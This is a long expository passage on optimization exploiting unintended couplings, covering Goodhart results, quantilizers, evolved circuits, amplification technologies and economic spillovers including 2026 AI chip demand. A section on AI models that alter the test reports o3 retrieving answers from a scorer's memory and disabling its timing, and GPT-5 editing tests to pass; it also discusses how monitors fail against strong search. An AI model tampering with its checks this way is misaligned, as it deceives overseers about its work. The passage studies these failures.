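In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso worked out when selecting for a flawed score still gives good results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They wrote the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an option and X is the error. A plan that scores well through a coupling its designers did not intend has a large X.

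The answer depends on the tails of X, which describe how quickly larger errors become rare. A light-tailed quantity, such as adult height, almost never takes extreme values. A heavy-tailed one, such as personal wealth, takes them much more often, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, selecting for higher and higher scores raises the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and V is not, the true value of the selected options falls back towards the average it would have without selection.

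The table shows this when V and the light-tailed error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³ and has a slightly smaller standard deviation of 0.87.

| Options selected | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
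| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.1 |

A developer who tried only mild selection would see no reason to worry about the heavy-tailed error, and might even prefer it.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained on a reward learned from human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which compares how often the two models produce each output. If the reward has a heavy tail, this penalty doesn't help much. Suppose the original model gives some response once in a billion times, and a faulty reward function gives it a million points. A new model that gives this response once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by 10 points, while its KL divergence is only about 0.0001.

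They then tested two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The rewards looked light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring texts. The best scored 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary output, and the original model would almost never have written it. These results are encouraging for those two models, but both score text. A planner's score may depend on money or other outcomes in the world, where heavy tails are common. The optimistic results also require the error and the true value to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues accept is probably not true in practice.

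### What an objective leaves out

Errors often arise because an objective leaves out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a robot whose objective includes only some of the things its owner values, all of which compete for limited resources. They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted quantity a little and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes.

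Their example is a system that recommends content. The owner values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, so the total value is 16. The system is told to maximize revenue plus engagement. The total first rises to its highest possible value of 20, when all four amounts equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Revenue plus engagement rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

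The four quantities are coupled only because they use the same attention and screen space. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted quantity can fall low enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

Even a small error can change which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. It receives a large reward for reaching the goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a faulty reward function gives the agent one twentieth of the goal's value for each step in the intermediate state, the best policy is to stay there forever and never reach the goal.

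### Searching less hard

Simon's satisficers would avoid some of this because they stop at a good enough option. But a satisficer might still build a powerful maximizer, since that can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

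Picking from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each plan in that fraction by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. The probability of any event, including a boundary crossing, can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q. The same limit applies to the expected harm from side effects, as long as harm is never negative. The table uses the earlier case, in which one plan in 10,000 crosses a boundary and scores follow a bell curve.

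| Fraction picked from | Highest possible chance of crossing | Average score of ordinary plans in that fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 4.0 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search that optimizes as hard as possible may narrow the choice to only bad apples.

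The limit is of little use unless it covers the whole course of action. An agent that makes 100 separate decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of crossing, has a 63 per cent chance of crossing at least once. MIRI's summary reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on which distribution counts as ordinary. If 1 per cent of ordinary plans were dangerous and scored well, the top 1 per cent could all be dangerous.

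In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers were unenthusiastic about this type of restraint. They expect it to reduce performance too much because it limits an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless. In the table, a score of 4 requires a fraction so small that the limit no longer guarantees anything.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

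Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran a search on a physical chip and found that the search had used couplings the chip's designers had meant engineers to ignore. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the search, which was for a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Thompson used a chip that a computer can rewire and let the search use 100 of its cells, without a clock or any outside components to time the signal. An evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random configurations, scored each one on the real chip, and bred the next 50 from the better ones with random changes. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The final circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

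Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, leaving it fixed if the circuit still worked just as well. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them stopped the circuit from working properly. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

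Engineers who use these chips treat the cells as logic gates that interact only through wires. This boundary works very well for prediction if the design follows the usual rules, which Thompson describes much as Simon might have. Engineers break a system into small parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this level by level. The evolutionary algorithm was free of these rules, which made its circuit less robust. The circuit's performance depended on temperature and fell by about 7 per cent when Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip.

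A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), report that 10 of 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough to pass the two-millisecond test. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

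A weakness in the scoring let the radio evolve. Layzell had found that transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Other circuits depended on an oscilloscope that happened to give them a path to ground, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. Bird and Layzell confirmed the oscilloscope's role in a simulation, where the circuit worked once they added an equivalent resistor. The evidence for the radio is less direct, but they confirmed that the circuits had the extremely high input resistance that a radio of this kind needs.

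Engineers now use this freedom on purpose. Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and radar, usually combine standard parts such as inductors and transmission lines. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead lets a program search nearly arbitrary patterns of metal. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), the group trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern would behave, replacing the slow simulations that had made such a search impractical. The group built an amplifier this way, and it delivered a measured 47 to 89 milliwatts at frequencies from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range.

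The group's *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) extends the search to the circuit as well as the metal around it, because the two are "strongly coupled" at these frequencies. It reports that the resulting designs often look unintuitive but can break trade-offs that limit known designs. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that one amplifier's layout reminded Sengupta of a QR code, and that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a separate group at the University of Southern California that also reports designs conventional engineering could not reach.

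These chips are weaker evidence about rare couplings than Thompson's circuit, because the designers already knew that pieces of metal interact at high frequencies and included those interactions in the model. The chips do show that the engineers' standard parts were a boundary drawn for people's convenience, and that better designs lay outside it. Designs without the standard parts are harder to understand, and Electronics For You reports on a framework that lets engineers choose how much performance to give up for a layout they can follow.

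### AI models that alter the test

Layzell's radio scored well without doing the job, and AI models that write software sometimes do the same. The nonprofit METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, reported an example in June 2025. It had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, o3's program found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. It also disabled a function that the scoring system needed to time the program properly. METR learned this by reading the model's code.

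METR found such behaviour in about 30 per cent of o3's 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of more than 1,000 attempts at a set of software tasks. METR thought a likely reason was that the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set. In ordinary programming, the code that checks a program doesn't affect how well the program works, so a programmer can ignore it when predicting performance. But if the programmer can change the checking code or read the answers from it, that code has a very large effect on the score.

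Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured the tendency more directly later in 2025. They changed the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the problems in one version of the experiment, using methods that included editing the tests and writing code that recognized particular test cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the unaltered problems. These rates come from 2025 models on tasks designed to elicit cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often current models cheat in normal use.

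### When a search stays inside

A search doesn't favor crossing a boundary if crossing brings no gain. Thompson remarked that his task would have been trivial with a clock, and a circuit that had one might never have needed stray coupling between cells. A lack of gain is plausible for problems that people already solve almost perfectly, or where an honest plan can reach the maximum score. It is much less plausible for open-ended objectives such as profit or speed, where there is usually something left to gain. Even a maximum gives little protection if the planner can't reach it honestly, as in the impossible programming problems.

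A search also stays within one domain if its options don't include plans that cross into another. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could not have produced their radio, because people simulate only the parts of the environment they think are relevant. The Princeton group's program can produce any pattern of metal, but its options don't include picking up a signal from a computer across the room. This restriction is realistic for a system that only fills in a design within a fixed format, but it is much harder to impose on an agent that writes and runs its own code, since people cannot list in advance everything that code might do.

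Search can also take too long. Suppose crossing takes ten correct choices in a row, each from ten options, and an attempt scores only when all ten are right. Random search would need about ten billion attempts on average, or 1,600 years at Thompson's five seconds per attempt. If each correct choice raised the score a little, much as each correct dial on Simon's safe clicks, 100 attempts would be enough, and they would take less than ten minutes. Thompson's own early experiments failed because their scoring gave no credit for partial progress. Time is therefore a barrier for blind search, but a planner that understands how the outside works does not have to search blindly, just as someone who knows what a door is can open it without trying thousands of random movements. Faster evaluation also shortens the search, as the neural network did for the radio chips.

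The last way to keep a search inside a domain is to penalize crossing its boundary or remove the reward for doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their robot does no harm if it keeps everything omitted from its objective at current levels. But someone has to identify the omitted things first, which they concede is difficult when there are many and they are unknown. They also show that people can keep an efficient robot useful by regularly updating its objective, if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The DeepMind paper describes an approach in which training ignores results beyond a short horizon and relies on a supervisor's approval instead. In experiments, this avoided some multi-step tricks, including one in which a model writes easy tests for itself and then passes them.

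A penalty works only on crossings that somebody detects. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of the plans that cross, and the penalty is large enough to rule those out, the share of crossing plans that remain falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The best of 100,000 plans then crosses about 9.5 per cent of the time instead of nearly always, but the best of ten million still crosses over 99.99 per cent of the time. So this monitor offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of plans compared.

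The monitor may also do worse than its test results suggest. *Embedded Agency* argues that failures in which something actively works against the measure are hard to observe until the search is powerful enough. A catch rate measured on randomly chosen crossings therefore doesn't show how the monitor will perform against a strong search. To find out, a developer would have to measure the catch rate on plans selected by a search of the same strength.

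## How does technology make weak couplings between scales strong?

A planner gains from a coupling only if its effect is large enough, and very small things usually have almost no effect on large ones. In a kilogram of natural uranium, about seven atomic nuclei split by themselves every second. Each split releases some fifty million times as much energy as breaking a chemical bond takes, but the seven together give off less than a billionth of a watt, which is too little to notice. Power stations and bombs get far more energy from splitting nuclei because people have arranged for each split to cause others.

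The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, defines a technology as a means to a human purpose and argues that every technology reliably exploits some effect. He separates the effect from the idea of using it: radio waves bounced off metal long before anyone thought of using them to detect aircraft. A working device also needs a main assembly that puts the idea into practice, and other assemblies that support it, regulate it and supply it with energy. In devices that amplify, these other assemblies often take most of the effort.

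### From one neutron to a city

Chemists can usually ignore what happens inside a nucleus. Simon used nuclei and molecules as an example of separate time-scales. By his figures, the surface of a nucleus vibrates at least a hundred million times as fast as a molecule does. A chain reaction connects the two scales. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons. Whether the reaction continues depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes.

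| k | Average number of splits after 80 generations, starting from one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

If each fission causes an average of two more (k = 2), the last of 80 generations alone would split almost half a kilogram of uranium and release as much energy as about 9,000 tonnes of TNT. In a bomb, the 80 generations take less than a microsecond. The first neutron supplies almost none of this energy, which the nuclei had stored since before the Earth formed.

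In a lump of natural uranium k is below 1, because only 0.7 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235 and the others absorb many of the neutrons. Neutrons also escape through the surface, so even a bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a reaction. A bomb must also hold together until enough generations have passed. A slow chain reaction has occurred naturally at least once, at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. Natural uranium then contained more than 3 per cent uranium-235, and groundwater slowed the neutrons, which made them much more likely to split it. The deposits ran as reactors, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years.

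According to Arthur, Leo Szilard had conceived of the chain reaction by 1933 and many physicists knew of it by the late 1930s, but it remained only an idea until the war. The main obstacle was separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. One method forced uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Even under ideal conditions, each unit enriched the uranium by a factor of only 1.0043. At that rate, raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 90 per cent takes at least 1,660 units in a row, and the real plant needed thousands. The gas also corroded the seals, so engineers had to develop new ones out of Teflon. The plant amplified the effect of a weight difference of less than 1 per cent between molecules to produce material for the chain reaction, which amplifies another weak effect.

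### Single photons and single molecules

A photomultiplier is a vacuum tube that turns a single photon, or particle of light, into a measurable electric current. The photon knocks an electron out of a coated surface. A voltage speeds the electron towards a metal plate, where it knocks out about four more, each of which does the same at the next plate. After ten plates there are about a million electrons, and the power supply provides nearly all their energy.

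The photomultiplier tubes lining the Super-Kamiokande tank would let it record the decay of a single proton. The tubes need a good vacuum and a steady voltage. All ten plates in a tube respond to the voltage, so raising it by 1 per cent raises the final number of electrons by around 7 per cent. Heat occasionally knocks out an electron in the dark, and the tube multiplies that electron too. The physicists therefore look for many tubes firing at almost the same moment. They also put the tank under a kilometre of rock to block most cosmic rays.

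An amplifying part may do nothing useful until someone builds the right circuit around it. In the early 1900s Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube, hoping to amplify feeble radio signals, but Arthur recounts in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* that it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the tube with other standard components and got a working amplifier. A slightly different combination gave an oscillator, which made modern radio transmitters possible. In a third combination, a small voltage could switch the tube on and off, and engineers later built early computers from such switches. Transistors now do all three jobs.

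The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) amplifies a chosen stretch of DNA. A machine heats the sample to about 95 °C, which separates the two strands of each molecule, then cools it so that primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the chosen stretch, can attach. An enzyme extends each primer into a full strand, which doubles the number of copies. Thirty doublings turn one molecule into about a billion, enough for a laboratory to analyze. A molecule left on a cigarette end can therefore affect a court's verdict.

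The energy for joining the new strands comes from their building blocks, which the technician adds to the mixture. The primers must match, the temperatures must be right, and the enzyme must survive the heat. Laboratories therefore use an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. If each cycle copies only 90 per cent of the molecules, thirty cycles give about 230 million copies instead of a billion. Laboratories also prepare samples in separate rooms, because a stray molecule from an earlier test would multiply just as fast as the one they want. Arthur notes that PCR combined existing methods for isolating DNA, separating its strands, attaching primers and rebuilding double strands.

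### Why most couplings stay weak

Temperature differences in Simon's building all fade, but small differences in an amplifier grow, as they do in weather. A much weaker signal therefore needs only a few more steps of amplification to reach the same strength. PCR can make about a billion copies from a thousand molecules in twenty doublings, and starting from a single molecule takes only ten more.

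Amplification has to draw on stored energy. *Amplifying systems and available energy* (1955) considers frictionless mechanical amplifiers arranged in a ring, with the last feeding the first. It concludes that the signal could not circulate indefinitely without new energy. Each step uses up energy or material that must be replaced, whether by fresh uranium, a power supply or new building blocks, and the amplification stops when the supply runs out.

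The signal must also stand out from noise before amplification starts, because amplifying both equally does not change their ratio. This is why a photomultiplier needs darkness and PCR needs clean equipment. A chain reaction is less demanding because any neutron can start it, but a bomb's designers must keep stray neutrons from starting it too early.

Some technologies add up weak effects instead of multiplying them. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) gives magnetic resonance imaging as an example of capturing a newly found phenomenon, the response of certain nuclei to magnetism. At body temperature, a typical hospital magnet lines up only about five more hydrogen nuclei per million with its field than against it. But in a cubic millimetre of water that surplus is about 300 trillion nuclei, and the scanner detects their combined signal. The scanner still needs a strong magnet, a source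 of radio waves and a room that keeps out other radio signals.

Most couplings meet none of these requirements. A granite kitchen worktop contains a little uranium, and occasionally one of its nuclei splits. The neutrons pass into the rock or the air, where they rarely split another nucleus, and the energy becomes heat, too little to distinguish from normal temperature changes. The coupling between the nuclei and the kitchen stays weak because nobody has gathered the fuel or built the mechanism for a chain reaction.

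Building the mechanism takes knowledge and time. Arthur points out that other scientists had noticed the effect of *Penicillium* mould on bacteria before Alexander Fleming did in 1928. Fleming saw how to use it, but lacked some of the skills needed to isolate, purify and stabilise the active substance. A team of biochemists at Oxford did that work, and usable penicillin arrived 13 years after Fleming's observation. Later users don't have to repeat such efforts. A technician can buy a PCR machine without knowing how to invent one, much as engineers could use de Forest's tube as a component. The difficulty of building a mechanism therefore does much less to keep scales separate once the mechanism has been invented.

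### Building boundaries on purpose

Engineers take as much care to keep some couplings weak as to make others strong. Arthur's account of the jet engine includes shrouds and seals that stop high-pressure gas from leaking, and a system that cools the turbine blades. Cartwright would call much of this shielding.

Nuclear reactors depend on a separation of time scales. About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late, typically after several seconds. Operators keep k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, so close to 1 that the reaction cannot sustain itself without these late neutrons. If k rises to 1.001, the power takes about a minute to triple, which gives the control rods, which absorb neutrons, time to move. If all the neutrons came at once, the power would triple in about a tenth of a second in a typical water-cooled reactor. The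 separation disappears if k rises more than about 0.65 per cent above 1.

Amplifiers can also create boundaries. A computer's logic gates use energy from the power supply to restore a slightly weak 1 to full strength, so small voltage errors do not build up from gate to gate. Programmers can therefore ignore voltages almost entirely.

### Elsasser and Simon on the living cell

In 1962 Simon was also arguing against the physicist Walter Elsasser, who thought that living things constantly amplify molecular detail. Elsasser had studied natural amplification elsewhere, explaining the Earth's magnetism by the motion of molten iron in its core. Harry Rubin's *Walter M. Elsasser* (1995) recounts that when colleagues doubted a moving fluid could create a magnetic field, the Cambridge physicist G. K. Batchelor calculated that turbulence in a conducting fluid would always amplify a stray field.

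Elsasser wrote about biology in *Quantum Mechanics, Amplifying Processes, and Living Matter* (1951) and then in a book, *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958). In a passage that Simon quoted, he argued that the structural details of protein molecules would eventually influence how the whole cell works. In a living organism, unlike a crystal, "the effects of microscopic structure cannot be simply averaged out", and their influence would reach every level. Simon replied in a footnote that Elsasser had ignored hierarchy. He argued that the details that control an organism's slow development can be separated from those that control the faster chemistry of its cells, so biologists could still hope to trace causes.

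Elsasser had a physical reason for his view. Rubin explains that many biochemical reactions involve energies close to those of random thermal motion, whereas engineers design computers to keep signals far above noise. Elsasser thought this made organisms fragile, meaning that small disturbances could produce large responses. He came to believe that some causal chains begin inside the organism and cannot be traced further back because they are lost in its complexity.

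Biologists have since found cases in which one molecule changes a whole cell. The bacterium *E. coli* makes a protein that pumps in lactose, but a repressor molecule attached to its DNA usually keeps production low. In *A Stochastic Single-Molecule Event Triggers Phenotype Switching of a Bacterial Cell*, Xie, Choi and Cai studied genetically identical cells given a moderate amount of an inducer, a chemical that loosens the repressor's hold. Some cells had many pumps and others had very few. When the repressor came off only one of its attachment points, the cell made a few pumps. Rarely, it came off the DNA completely, and the cell made a large burst of them. The pumps bring in more inducer, which helps keep the repressor off, so the cell keeps making many pumps.

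This rare coupling has a multiplied effect, powered by the cell's food. It also counts against Simon's answer, because a molecular event that is over within minutes can set a state that the cell's descendants keep for many generations. But Choi, Xie and Shakhnovich (2010), in *Stochastic switching in gene networks can occur by a single-molecule event*, showed that switching can also take many molecular steps, and other simulations of the lactose system found that the repressor's release is not the only cause of switching.

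How well averaging works depends on how many molecules do the same job. Random fluctuations in a count of N independent molecules are typically about 1/√N of the total, or 0.1 per cent for a million molecules and about 30 per cent for ten. An *E. coli* cell has only about ten repressors and usually one or a few copies of the gene they control, so averaging fails for both. It works very well for the cell's billions of water molecules, so Simon's argument holds for them.

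DNA is the clearest case for Elsasser. The physicist Howard Pattee stressed that life depends on writing and reading hereditary records at the level of single molecules. Sickle-cell disease comes from a one-letter change in a gene. A person who inherits the change from both parents carries it in a few trillion cells, which descend from one fertilised egg through the equivalent of more than 40 doublings.

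Even so, Simon's advice not to despair has held up better than Elsasser's belief that the causes would be untraceable. Biologists traced the lactose switch to a particular molecule and sickle-cell disease to a change in a particular DNA letter, and ordinary chemistry explains how both work. In *Physics and biology*, a review that discussed Elsasser's ideas, Vol'kenshtein (1973) had already rejected what he called "physical vitalism", the view that existing physics contradicts biology. Molecular details do affect higher levels, but through a limited number of channels that researchers can find.

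Cells also insulate these channels. The enzymes that copy DNA make a mistake about once in every 100,000 letters. At that rate, a human cell would make about 120,000 mistakes each time it divides. Proofreading and repair, which both use energy, cut that number to a handful or fewer.

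## Does an economic domain stay separate when one actor is large?

Economists usually work out how a bad harvest affects the price of wheat by holding wages, interest rates and all other prices fixed, although the price of wheat affects each of them a little. Ando and Simon wanted their theorem to justify this practice, called partial equilibrium analysis. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found similar results for the long-run behaviour of prices in a nonlinear system.

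The economist Léon Walras objected to studying one market alone because a change there moves other prices, which then affect that market in turn. Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, replies that the objection also applies to Walras's theory of all markets at once, since that theory must take some things as given too. Schlicht argues that something can be held fixed if it changes slowly compared with the process under study and the process has little effect on it. The second condition depends partly on who is acting, so a bakery can treat the price of flour as given, but a government that buys a fifth of the harvest cannot.

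### What a purchase does to a price

When a buyer wants more of something, sellers must produce more or other buyers must take less. The price rises until these two responses cover the extra demand. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers raise output for each 1 per cent rise in price, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut back. Roughly,

price change = extra demand as a share of the market / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of other buyers' demand)

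The table shows what happens when one buyer doubles its purchases. The elasticities might add up to only 0.25 if, for instance, sellers need years to build new factories.

| Buyer's share of the market | Price rise if the elasticities add up to 1 | Price rise if they add up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |

If the elasticities add up to 1, a bakery with 0.1 per cent of the flour market can plan as if the price were fixed and overspend by only 0.1 per cent, while a buyer with 20 per cent of the market would overspend by about 20 per cent. The formula is less accurate for the largest changes.

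When the bakery spends an extra $1 million in a flour market worth $1 billion a year, it raises everyone else's bills by about the same amount in total, but so many buyers share the increase that none of them notices. The large buyer raises every other bill by a fifth, which raises costs in each market that uses flour. If flour makes up a tenth of the cost of bread, bread becomes about 2 per cent more expensive to bake.

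In Simon's building, the error from ignoring the next room grew with time. A price increase often shrinks with time because sellers can build more factories, but by then it has had time to affect more markets.

### What a mostly empty table leaves out

Simon based his claim that the economy is nearly decomposable on input-output tables, which list how much each industry buys from every other. He wrote that the large numbers in these tables follow the main flows of raw materials and half-finished goods, but he printed no table and gave no value for ε. He made an exception for household consumption, which is linked to most industries and makes up about two thirds of the US economy. Anything that changes many households' incomes therefore affects most markets.

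A mostly empty table of purchases between industries does not mean that disturbances stay local. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) compares economies with different supply networks, including a ring, in which each industry buys from one neighbour, and a star, in which one industry supplies all the others. With 500 industries, the table has 250,000 entries, and only about 500 are nonzero in both cases.

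Suppose each industry's productivity varies independently by about 6 per cent, and bought-in goods make up 55 per cent of its costs, the US average. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, total output in the ring varies by about 0.3 per cent, because gains and losses in different industries mostly cancel out. In the star it varies by about 3.3 per cent, because the central supplier's gains and losses affect every industry. The difference comes from how unequal the industries are as suppliers, and the number of empty entries has no effect.

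The US economy lies between one in which all industries are equally important and one dominated by a single supplier. Its largest direct suppliers include wholesale trade, real estate, electric power and steel. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that if the economy had 2,295 equally important industries, independent shocks would make its output vary by only about 0.1 per cent. When they allowed for inequality between suppliers, the estimate rose to about 1.8 per cent, close to the observed 2 per cent. They called this calculation merely suggestive because it extends a pattern from about 500 industries to several times as many.

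Firms can also depend on each other through shared suppliers. In November 2008 Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked the US Senate to rescue his rivals General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies used many of the same suppliers, and Mulally said that the collapse of either rival could disrupt Ford's production within days, if not hours.

### Firms large enough to move a country

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, made a similar argument about the size of firms. The typical firm's productivity growth varies by about 12 per cent a year. If firms' fortunes are independent, the variation in the whole economy is

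12% × √(sum of the squares of each firm's sales as a share of GDP)

If the US economy had a million firms of equal size, independent shocks to each would give annual GDP growth a standard deviation of only 0.012 per cent, too little to matter. With the actual sizes of US firms in 2008, the figure is 0.63 per cent. The 100 largest firms had sales worth 29 per cent of GDP on average, and Gabaix found that shocks specific to them explained about a third of the variation in US growth.

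Gabaix's estimate of one third depends on separating a firm's own luck from events that affect many firms at once, which is hard to do, but he got similar results with stricter controls for common shocks. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean later used data on all French firms from 1990 to 2007 in *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations* and found that firm-specific changes mattered about as much as changes common to a sector or the country.

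A firm's importance also depends on the size of the economy around it. Nokia accounted for 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000, but the same company would have had little effect on US growth. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that large firms help explain why smaller countries, and those more open to trade, have less stable economies.

### Why small changes are a poor guide to large ones

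In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for how one industry affects the whole economy. If productivity in an industry falls by 1 per cent, total output falls by 1 per cent multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If those sales equal 2 per cent of GDP, output falls by 0.02 per cent. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) showed that this rule can be inaccurate when the change in productivity is large.

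Suppose an economy spends 2 per cent of its income on oil and cannot use less oil per unit of output, and that oil becomes four times as costly to produce. Hulten's rule, with the share kept at 2 per cent, gives a loss of about 2.7 per cent of output. The actual loss is about 5.7 per cent. As oil gets more expensive, its share of spending rises to 7.5 per cent, so each further 1 per cent rise in its cost reduces output by more than the last. If people could easily replace oil with something else, the share would fall and the rule would overstate the loss.

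Baqaee and Farhi applied this to the oil shocks of the 1970s in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* and found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact on world output. A 2017 draft gave a larger increase, from 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of world GDP, so the exact multiple depends on the calibration. A planner who measures a coupling from small, ordinary changes can therefore underestimate its strength several-fold when a change is large, especially for goods that are hard to replace.

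### The AI industry's purchases in 2026

The AI industry is now large enough to test these ideas, most clearly in memory chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that sales of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, were worth nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. Shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent, so the average price per unit was about four and a half times as high.

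Some of that increase comes from a shift towards high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type that AI systems need. But ordinary chips have also become much more expensive. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the price of one standard chip had set a record for nineteen months in a row and more than doubled in a year.

Because memory output hardly grew, the AI industry's purchases left less for other buyers. *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026) reports that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory in Hong Kong rose from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, and that one shop manager said business had halved. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) reports weaker sales of cheap phones and computers, which hurt makers of low-priced devices more than premium brands. A phone maker that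 left data centres out of its forecasts would have missed one of the main influences on its costs.

Memory prices have risen because of suppliers' decisions as well as AI demand. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's advanced memory, and they have chosen to direct supply towards AI. *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, 2026) reports that the price rises had become a competition issue by July. Price and shipment data cannot show how much each cause contributes, because output would look equally flat whether factories were full or sellers were holding back. The adjustment will be slow in either case, and Samsung's finance chief expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028.

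A buyer's share of the electricity market depends on where one draws the market's edge. Data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. But power is costly to send over long distances, so their share of a regional grid matters more. PJM, which runs the grid in parts of 13 eastern US states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. In its July 2024 auction, this price rose about ninefold. PJM's official market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total. Plant closures and stricter rules on how much each plant could be counted on to supply also raised the price.

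The AI industry's effect on finance is harder to detect. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that the largest cloud companies are paying for a rising share of their AI spending with borrowed money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) cites Bank of England estimates that these companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 per cent of all bond borrowing by financially strong companies.

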